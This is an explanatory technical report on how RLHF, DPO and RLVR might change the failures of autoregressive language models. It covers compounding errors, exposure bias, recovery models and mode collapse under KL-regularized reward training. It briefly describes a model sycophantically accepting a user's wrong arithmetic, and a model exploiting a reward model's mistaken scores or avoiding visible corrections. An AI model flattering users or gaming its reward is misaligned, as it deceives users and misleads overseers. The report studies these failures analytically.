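# Does training on human feedback change how language models fail when they generate text?

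## How a transformer generates text and what human feedback training changes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. To write an answer, the software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An early mistake therefore stays in the input for every later token.

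Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) further trains a language model that has already learned to continue text. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This changes the probabilities the language model assigns to tokens but not the procedure for picking and appending them, so it is not obvious in advance which failures of text generation RLHF should affect.

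### Generation, one token at a time

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original design had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. The GPT, Llama and Qwen models keep only the decoder (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so the prompt and the answer pass through the same network as a single sequence.

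The model's probability for a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to x_T, is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any distribution over texts, including the distribution of flawless ones, factors this way. Autoregressive generation follows this product from left to right, producing each token conditioned on all the earlier ones. Whether errors accumulate depends on how good the individual factors are, especially after a prefix that already contains a mistake, and not on the factorization itself.

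Attention layers carry information from one position to another. For each position, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from other positions. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. Vaswani and colleagues added a mask to the decoder that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. With this masking, called causal attention, position t can draw only on tokens up to t.

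A final softmax turns the network's output scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models). Before this step, the sampler usually divides the scores by a number called the temperature. In an invented example, the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations matter, with scores of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. Sydney's probability is about 24% at temperature 1, 12% at 0.5 and 31% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

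Suppose the sampler draws "Sydney". The network's next input is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the same tokens it would receive if a user had typed all six words. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this step formally: given a prompt c, the model outputs a token o₁, and the next input is the concatenation [c, o₁]. The model can go on to write "or rather Canberra", but the loop never removes a token, so "Sydney" remains in the context.

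Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, which chat systems use to wrap each message in special tokens that mark it as the system's, the user's or the assistant's. The result is still one flat sequence of tokens. A chat model can thus distinguish the user's turn from its own, but no label inside the assistant's turn separates tokens the sampler drew from tokens somebody pasted in. Researchers rely on this missing label when they plant errors in what a model reads as its own earlier output.

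### Learning from other people's text

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. The causal mask lets the network compute this loss at every position of a document in one parallel pass. The prefix at each position comes from the real document, which is called teacher forcing.

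Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to continue from its own wrong guesses. Suppose the training text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 67% and "Sydney" 24%. Its loss at that position is about 0.4 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). At the next position the prefix still contains "Canberra", because the prefix comes from the document and not from the model. When the same model generates text, it will pick "Sydney" about one time in four and have to continue from there.

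Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on correct prefixes and generating from the model's own, possibly wrong, ones. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, express it as the difference between the distribution of contexts that the source of the training text produces and the distribution that the model produces under a given decoding method. In their account, a poor token that makes the context unfamiliar raises the chance of another, which makes the context even less familiar.

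"Correct" in this definition means only that the prefix came from the corpus. Web text is full of mistakes, some of which the writers go on to correct, so pretraining does show a model wrong statements and what people write after them, but not the model's own mistakes. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) also points out that a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution under ordinary teacher forcing. Its own prefixes would then look like the corpus, and there would be no mismatch. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalize to contexts outside the training data, and its size has to be measured. Researchers have disputed that size for years, and the dispute bears on a well-known argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that errors in autoregressive models must compound with length.

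### The steps of RLHF

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that, as Lambert describes, the prompt tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict prompts. SFT is still teacher forcing, because the model predicts each token of an answer from text the contractor wrote and not from its own output. This step therefore does not directly remove any exposure bias the base model had.

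Next comes the preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer they had replaced so that it returned a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The loss for one pair is

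loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a lead of 3 points for the preferred answer, the probability is 95% and the loss drops to 0.05. Nothing else enters the loss. Truth affects the score only so far as it affected what the labelers chose.

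The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their own training groups with 72% accuracy, and those of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues report that they put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

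The last step is policy optimization ("policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model that acts). The SFT model receives a prompt from a set of about 31,000, samples a complete answer with the ordinary generation loop, and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximize the average of

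r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

over answers y that the current model π has itself produced. Here π₀ is the SFT model, kept frozen for reference. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, that answer loses 2.3β from its score. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, while a small one leaves it free to chase reward, including reward that the reward model gives by mistake. The best possible policy under this objective has a known formula, which matters later for the theory of what reward training does to a model's range of outputs.

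Policy optimization is the first step in which the language model trains on its own outputs. Labelers rank its answers in the previous step, but only the reward model learns from them. Researchers use "on-policy" for text that the model itself has produced and for training on that text. If the model writes "Sydney" during policy optimization, the score covers the whole answer, including whatever the model writes next, and the update acts on those later tokens too. So RLHF could in principle teach recovery, a return to correct output after an error, which teacher forcing on other people's text can teach only indirectly.

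How much this step teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes depends on the reward. The reward model gives the whole answer a single score, so an answer that goes wrong and then corrects itself is compared with answers that never went wrong and with wrong answers that read smoothly. If labelers prefer the smooth wrong answers, training discourages recovery. The step also isn't purely on-policy. For the version they call "InstructGPT", Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary pretraining updates, which use teacher forcing, to protect performance on public benchmarks.

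### DPO and RLVR

Post-training means everything done to a model after pretraining, and it now includes much more than the original RLHF procedure. Two other methods need separate names because much of the evidence is about them, not RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but trains no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple classification-style loss and without reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss is

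loss = −log σ( β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] )

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces each answer's score with β times the log of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability under the reference model π₀, the model at the start of training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model brings in the KL constraint implicitly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' values. Lambert observes that DPO often makes both answers less probable, the rejected one by more, so some probability moves to texts outside the pair.

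DPO's lack of sampling during training matters more for exposure bias. The model learns from a fixed set of answers, and another model may have written all of them. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, learned from preferred answers written by a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers written by one with 0.6 billion. Other teams, such as the one behind the open model Tülu 3, include some answers from the model being trained. A finding about "DPO models" can therefore concern models trained on prefixes they would never have written.

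Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the sampling used in RLHF but replaces the human preference with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. The reward does not depend on style, tone or agreement with the user. Many developers of reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering) have removed the KL penalty from this stage, since a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

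| Training | Whose text forms the prefix | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of the corpus | The actual next token |
| SFT | Human contractors or another model | The actual next token of an example answer |
| RLHF | The model itself | A reward model's score for the whole answer |
| DPO | Whoever wrote the stored pairs, sometimes the model | Which of two stored answers the judge preferred |
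| RLVR | The model itself | A program's check of the result |

In practice, these training methods overlap. In rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the model then learns to imitate the selected answers through ordinary SFT, which amounts to teacher forcing on the model's own text. Full training recipes combine several methods in sequence. Tülu 3 went through SFT on roughly a million examples, preference training on roughly a million pairs, and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, with preference-based reward models used only in the last stage. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish the full details of their recipes. Comparing a base model with the finished chat model measures the combined effect of all the stages,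 and separating their effects requires checkpoints saved between them.

### The failures at issue

None of these methods changes the model's architecture or how it generates text. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. The reward model is not used after training, and the finished model has the same causal mask, the same softmax and the same loop that feeds each token back in. Only the weights change, but the effect can be large. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's, a difference that includes the effect of SFT. Any claim that autoregressive generation gives a model a fixed error rate has to explain how errors could fall this much while the generation procedure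 stayed the same.

"Failure" covers several different things in this literature, and RLHF need not push them all the same way. The examples below are invented.

- A *self-conditioned error* is an error made more likely by the model's own earlier errors in its context. Having written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model places the federal parliament there as well.
- *Repetition* is a loop over the same words or phrases: "He went to the shop and then he went to the shop and then he went to the shop".
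- *Fabrication*, which many papers call hallucination, is the confident statement of something without basis. The model cites a court case that no court ever heard.
- *Diversity collapse* is the narrowing of the range of outputs a model gives to the same prompt. Out of a hundred requests for a cat's name, ninety return "Luna".
- *Miscalibration* is a gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, as when it claims 90% certainty on questions of which it gets 60% right.
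- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The user insists that seven times eight is 54, and the model apologizes and accepts the correction.

These failures relate to the generation loop in different ways. Self-conditioned errors and most repetition occur because the model's output becomes part of its input. A fabricated citation may be the first error in an answer, although it often leads to more fabrications. Sycophancy is a response to the user's input. Researchers can detect diversity collapse and miscalibration only by examining many samples or many questions.

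The question of whether RLHF changes how models fail therefore has to be split into three before any evidence can help answer it. Does RLHF make first errors rarer, meaning errors in a context that was correct until then? Once an error is in the context, does RLHF change what follows, either further errors or recovery? And does RLHF add errors that the model did not make before?

Counting the mistakes in finished answers does not separate how often a model first goes wrong from how many further mistakes it then makes. If a base model goes wrong in 20 answers out of 100 and makes two further mistakes each time, and a trained version goes wrong in only 10 but makes five further mistakes each time, both make 60 mistakes per 100 answers. Yet the trained model goes wrong half as often and makes two and a half times as many further mistakes when it does.

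## The theory of compounding errors

The best-known argument that autoregressive models must fail on long texts comes from Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made it. He set it out on X in March 2023, in a thread that the Japanese web note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces. Let e be the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

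P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

and this shrinks exponentially as n grows. The tree is a picture from his talks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, drew the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences. A model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has stepped out of the small tree, and the formula gives it no way back in.

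If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 500-token answer is entirely correct 0.7% of the time. Halving e raises this to 8.2%, but a 1,000-token answer is then entirely correct only 0.7% of the time. For a 500-token answer to be entirely correct 90% of the time, e would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one error in 4,700 tokens.

LeCun granted in the thread that training can make e smaller and that RLHF may do so too. But he wrote that RLHF leaves token production autoregressive, and so still subject to exponential divergence. On this view, RLHF can make first errors rarer but cannot change what follows them. In the Harvard lecture he concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". As evidence he cited *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, which found that language models' accuracy on tasks such as multiplication fell steeply as the numbers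 got longer.

### What the formula assumes

In the blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

The risk of error varies by position. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", the model is much more likely to go wrong at "Canberra" than at "which". If the risk at position t is eₜ, the probability of an error-free answer is the product of all the terms (1 − eₜ). As the answer gets longer, this product goes to zero only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. Suppose 50 tokens in an answer carry a risk of 1% each and the rest carry none. The answer is then error-free about 60% of the time, whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000. The chance of an error therefore depends on the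 number of hard decisions, which may be small in a long, padded answer but large in a long proof or program.

The risk of an error can also rise with length. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had GPT-4 play chess against the program Stockfish, giving GPT-4 the full list of moves at every turn. By the commenter's account, GPT-4 played legal and decent moves until about the 25th, when it lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves. This was only one game with one prompt, but no illegal move came before the failure, so the failure seems to have become more likely because the position was harder to reconstruct, not because of an earlier error.

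LeCun himself has flagged the assumption that errors are independent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he called it "a very strong assumption". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, and by then his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. But if no error can be repaired, only the first one counts, so it doesn't matter whether later errors depend on it. The chain rule then gives (1 − e)ⁿ without assuming independence, provided that e, the chance of an error at a position given that everything before it was right, is constant.

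Dependence between errors does matter when it comes from the prompt. Suppose the model never errs on half of all prompts and has a 2% chance of error at each token on the other half. The average risk is still 1% per token, as before, but about 50% of 500-token answers contain no errors, rather than 0.7%, because all the errors fall on the harder half of the prompts.

LeCun's own account of fine-tuning fits this pattern. When Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a gravitational pull on the model, LeCun answered that developers can fine-tune a system on perhaps 80% of what people ask, since people ask similar things. The rest is a long tail of prompts that no training set covers. There, he said, a string of random characters or a few words swapped into another language can be enough to make the output nonsense. If he is right, success on long answers levels off at around 80% instead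 of decaying to zero. The long tail is a serious problem, but it is about which prompts have a high e, and it would affect a model that answered in a single step just as much.

Most of the dispute is about repair, in which a model makes an error and then corrects it. Whether "The capital of Australia is Sydney, or rather Canberra" belongs to the tree of correct answers is a matter of definition. If it does, e counts only the errors that the model fails to correct, and may be far below the rate of all errors. If it doesn't, e is the ordinary error rate, and the formula gives the chance of an answer with no errors at all, which is a stricter standard than most readers need. The argument sounds conclusive when e is assumed to be as high as the ordinary error rate and also to count only errors that the model never corrects, but nothing in the formula guarantees that one number has both properties.

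### The replies on LessWrong

The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* (2023) answers a version of the argument by a commenter named Razied, who describes a mechanism for the errors, whereas LeCun gives only a rate. Razied's example is also chess. A model writing an analysis of a game states that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess book writers do not make that mistake, so in the training data such a statement is reliable evidence about the board. The model therefore continues as if the queen were gone, which makes its context even less like a chess book, and the moves become nonsense.

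Razied attributes this drift to training by pure imitation, not to autoregressive generation. He argues that a model trained on many examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections would stay coherent for a long time, because it would correct each small deviation as it arose. He doubted that such a dataset could exist, since he thought it would have to be many times the size of the internet. LeCun agrees that language models drift but blames the generation loop. The disagreement matters for RLHF because RLHF partly replaces imitation training but leaves the generation loop unchanged.

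The post replies that the dataset may not need to be so large, because a model that has learned to correct small deviations never reaches the large ones. Ordinary text might contain enough of the pattern of human thought for a model to learn to correct itself. The author calls this speculative.

A commenter replies more bluntly that LeCun is wrong because "inner monologue works". A model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong intermediate answer, then correct it and end on the right one. The probability of a correct final answer then falls and rises again, which cannot happen if errors only accumulate. This refutes the claim that no error can be repaired, but it doesn't show how often models repair their errors. If repairs are rare, the process can behave almost as if there were none.

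LeCun's defender in that exchange fell back on a claim about probability instead of truth. Let p be the distribution of human text and q that of the model. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under p of about exp(−n·H(p)), where H is the entropy per token. A typical text by the model has a probability under p of about exp(−n·[D(q‖p) + H(q)]), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per token. The ratio between the two is exp(−nτ), with

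τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

If τ is positive, the model's texts become exponentially improbable by human standards as they get longer, and the model has to continue from contexts it has never seen.

The derivation is correct, but it implies little about errors. Suppose the writers in a corpus choose "but" three times out of four and "however" once, and a model does the reverse. After 100 such choices, a typical text by the model is about 10²⁴ times less probable under the corpus than a typical human text, but these choices don't make any statement in it less true. The post's author makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that almost any two distributions over n variables diverge exponentially in n and that what matters is whether each next step makes sense. The commenter also argued that τ is positive, but it need not be. At a low temperature, a model can write text that is more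 probable under p than typical human text, because it keeps choosing the most likely words.

### A model with recovery

Miranda proposes testing whether real systems fit (1 − e)ⁿ or a chain with two states, on track and off track. In the chain, a system that is on track goes off with probability e at each step, and a system that is off track returns with probability r. The test would compare both models with a plot of success against length, but the post reports no results.

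In the two-state model, suppose the system has a chance e = 0.01 of going off track at each step and, once off, a chance r = 0.05 of returning. A stretch on track then lasts 100 steps on average and a stretch off track lasts 20, so in the long run the system is on track for 100 out of every 120 steps, or 83%. In general, the long-run share is r/(e + r), which does not depend on the length of the text.

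| Length in steps | Never erred | On track at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 83% |

Both columns describe the same system. The "never erred" probability stays at (1 − e)ⁿ whatever r is, since recovering from an error doesn't change the fact that it happened. Whether the system almost always fails at 500 steps or succeeds five times out of six therefore depends on whether a corrected answer counts as a success. It does for a student who wants the answer to a sum, but not for an agent that has already sent money to the wrong account.

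In this model, the effect of RLHF depends on both the error rate e and the recovery rate r, so it can't be judged from a lower error rate alone. Suppose training halves e to 0.005. If r stays at 0.05, the long-run share on track rises from 83% to 91%, the same gain as from doubling r with e unchanged. If training halves r as well, the share stays at 83%. If r drops to 0.01, perhaps because the trained model defends what it has written, the share falls to 67%, even though flawless 500-step answers become twelve times as common.

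Miranda's test concerns recovery in systems that pair a language model with a verifier, such as the checker of the proof language Lean. The verifier rejects an invalid step so that the system can back up and try again. The rejected step can then disappear from the context, which never happens in plain autoregressive generation. Even if the recovery model fits these systems well, that would not show that a chat model recovers unaided.

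Because the wrong token stays in the text, e may not return to its old value after a correction. If e starts at 0.01 and every error adds one percentage point to it for the rest of the answer, while r remains 0.05, the system will on average have made and recovered from nine errors by about step 460. At that point e is 0.10, the next stretch on track will last only about 10 steps on average, and the share on track at these rates has fallen to 33%. This is the simplest form of self-conditioned error, in which the system recovers from every error at the same average speed but still gets steadily worse with length. In this case LeCun's conclusion holds even though his premises fail. Researchers have tested whether e really rises after errors by planting mistakes in what models read as their own earlier output.

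### The bounds from imitation learning

Researchers working on robots and games encountered the same problem before it came up in language models, and they proved theorems about it. In imitation learning, a learner trains to predict an expert's action in each state the expert visits while performing a task. For a language model, the expert is the author of the training text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, so pretraining and SFT are both imitation learning.

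*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert such a learner can do over T steps. If the learner's error rate is ε in states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, where its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it incurs the full loss at every remaining step. T is squared because that mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and up to T steps can remain. If the loss counts wrong steps, ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 10 extra wrong steps out of 100, and 40 out of 200.

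Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner performs the task, the expert labels each state the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, it has seen what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In a racing game, a learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, because those laps contained almost no examples of getting back to the middle of the road. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

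For a learner trained on the states it visits itself, the bound on the total number of wrong steps is roughly uTε. T is the length of the sequence, ε is the learner's error rate in those states, and u is the largest number of wrong steps that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over right after it. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the total grows as Tε. With ε = 0.001, that gives 0.1 wrong steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200. If it takes 20 steps to get back on track, the totals are 2 and 4, still proportional to length. But if a mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Training on the learner's own states therefore helps only with mistakes that can be repaired.

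Errors in language modelling may also compound less than the squared bound suggests. T²ε is the worst case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation with a logarithmic loss, the kind used in pretraining and SFT, can keep error growth proportional to T without training on the learner's own states. This result requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, which human writers do not do, but it shows that imitation does not necessarily make errors compound.

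Experiments give conflicting evidence about how much errors compounded in text generators that predate chat models. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), He, Zhang and colleagues gave language models prefixes taken either from real text or from the model's own output, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were severe, the real prefixes should have led to much better text, and the gap should have widened as the prefixes grew longer. The gap was small and did not appear to widen. Even after a scrambled prefix, the models tended to return to reasonable prose, which the researchers called self-recovery. Arora and colleagues (2022), who defined exposure bias using the imitation-learning framework, found that errors did accumulate during generation and that this accumulation was associated with poor text.

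The results conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. He et al. judged the continuations, while Arora et al. tracked how far the model's predictions strayed during generation. Neither result is much evidence about factual errors. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia and then describes the parliament buildings on its harbour has recovered by any measure of fluency, but it is still building on a false claim. Both groups also used models much smaller than current ones, and none had been trained with RLHF.

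### Why training on the model's own text should help

The bounds give a reason to use reinforcement learning. If errors compound because a model never trains on the states its own mistakes lead to, it should train on text it has generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues argued this for text generation in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), seven years before InstructGPT. They started with ordinary next-token training, then had the model write the last few words of each sentence and rewarded it for the quality of the whole sentence. They gradually increased the number of words the model wrote until it was writing everything. The resulting models scored higher on summarization, translation and image captioning than models with next-token training alone. However, the reward was the same automatic score that the researchers used for evaluation, so part of the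 gain may have come from optimizing for that score rather than from better handling of the model's own prefixes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why imitation produces Razied's chess error in particular. The people who wrote the training data knew things that the text does not show. A chess author, for example, can see the board when he writes that the queen was captured. A model that has learned to predict such authors treats that sentence as evidence about a board, even when the model wrote the sentence itself and no board exists. The paper also describes a second failure, in which a model that predicts a mixture of good and bad players plays too cautiously because it chooses each move as if a mediocre player might make the next one. In the paper's theory, retraining the model on its own actions and their results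 removes both failures, because the model then learns what its own actions are evidence for. The paper's demonstrations used small models in simple environments.

RLHF uses the on-policy training these arguments call for, but its feedback is much less detailed than DAgger's. For a 500-token answer, DAgger would supply 500 labels, each giving the token an expert would have written at that point, while RLHF supplies a single score. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each position, which helps divide the credit among the tokens, but the model still gets no label for what it should have written after "Sydney".

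DAgger also assumes an expert who knows the right action in every state, while the raters in RLHF know only which answer they prefer. Training doesn't penalize errors that the raters miss, and if they dislike visible corrections, the model learns to make fewer of them, which lowers r.

The model also gets few chances to learn to recover from rare mistakes. If InstructGPT had answered each of its 31,000 training prompts once, a mistake that occurs in one answer out of 10,000 would have appeared about three times. The model must also produce a correction by chance before a reward can reinforce it. If it corrects one such error in a hundred, the training run will probably contain no example of a correction. Mistakes that arise only on prompts outside the training set, in LeCun's long tail, never occur during training.

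Reinforcement learning can also raise the reward by teaching the model to avoid errors, which is easier than teaching it to recover from them. As the model makes fewer errors during training, it gets less practice in continuing from them. RLHF could therefore greatly reduce e while barely changing r.

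## The theory of how reward training reshapes outputs

How much RLHF changes the error rate e or the recovery rate r depends on its objective and on how close training comes to the best solution of that objective. Much of the objective's effect can be worked out in theory because its optimal policy has an exact formula. This formula gives the probability that perfect training would assign to every answer, including answers that begin with a mistake.

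### The best possible policy

As before, RLHF maximizes the average of R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the reward minus the KL penalty, over the model's own answers. The reward is now R because r stands for the recovery rate, and the notation omits the prompt, which stays fixed.

Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and dividing by the constant Z that makes the results sum to one:

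π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for R(y) gives β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). When that expression replaces R(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

objective = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

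| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 48.5% | 18.2% |
| B | 30% | 1.2 | 35.6% | 80.8% |
| C | 20% | 0.8 | 15.9% | 1.0% |

With β = 1, the optimum stays close to the reference model, and A remains the most common answer although B has the higher reward. With β = 0.1, B becomes the most common answer. The average reward rises from 1.02 under the reference model to 1.04 at β = 1 and 1.16 at β = 0.1. A model that always wrote B would get 1.2.

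### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence that y is a good answer, and π* as the posterior. In this view, training approximates the posterior.

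On this reading, β sets how strongly the evidence counts. If raters choose B over A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry model behind the reward model fits a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the scores enter training on that same scale, the optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.5. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, as if ten independent comparisons had each favoured B by the same margin, though the raters supplied no such extra evidence.

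Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the answers tied for the top score. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training has explored every possible answer. They call the result distribution collapse, and argue that the penalty lets a model keep the fluency and variety of the reference model. They also distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach the target. Either problem could cause a model to give the same answer every time.

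### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual target is often narrow even with the penalty in place. Their argument starts from the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

log(π*(B)/π*(A)) = log(π₀(B)/π₀(A)) + (R(B) − R(A))/β

This equation divides reward differences by β and then exponentiates them. If the reference model considers two answers equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap means that raters would pick the better answer only 52.5% of the time. This comparison combines a β familiar from training on automatic checks with a reward fitted to human choices, so it doesn't describe InstructGPT,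 but it shows how the objective can turn a slight preference into near certainty.

The equation also gives the value of β at which two answers are equally probable. In the three-answer example, this happens for A and B at β = 0.39. Above that value, A is more probable because the reference model gives it a higher probability, and below it, B is more probable because its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise predicted that the preferred answer in a simulated problem with 100 possible outputs would switch at about β = 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

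If the two answers have equal rewards, as two correct solutions do under RLVR, the second term vanishes and the answers keep their reference ratio whatever β is. If the reference model writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two proofs. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

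The result for unequal rewards supports the claim of collapse better than the result for equal rewards, because unequal rewards can narrow a broad distribution. Equal rewards only preserve whatever narrowness the reference model already had among its correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as failures because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, a stricter standard than keeping the variety a model started with.

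Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the same objective has a broader optimum. The algorithm sets a threshold for a good answer and, in each batch of samples, picks as its anchor the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. It then gives every good answer y the reward

R(anchor) + β log(π₀(anchor)/π₀(y))

The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, with a threshold of 1.0, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0, while B's reward becomes 1.05. The optimum then gives A and B 48.7% each and C 2.6%. But B loses its advantage over A, because MARA ignores reward differences above the threshold.

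GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with two right answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to print either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs without MARA ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs printed the two numbers nearly equally often. The ordinary runs illustrate the formula poorly, though, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's ratio. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something other than the optimum caused the collapse.

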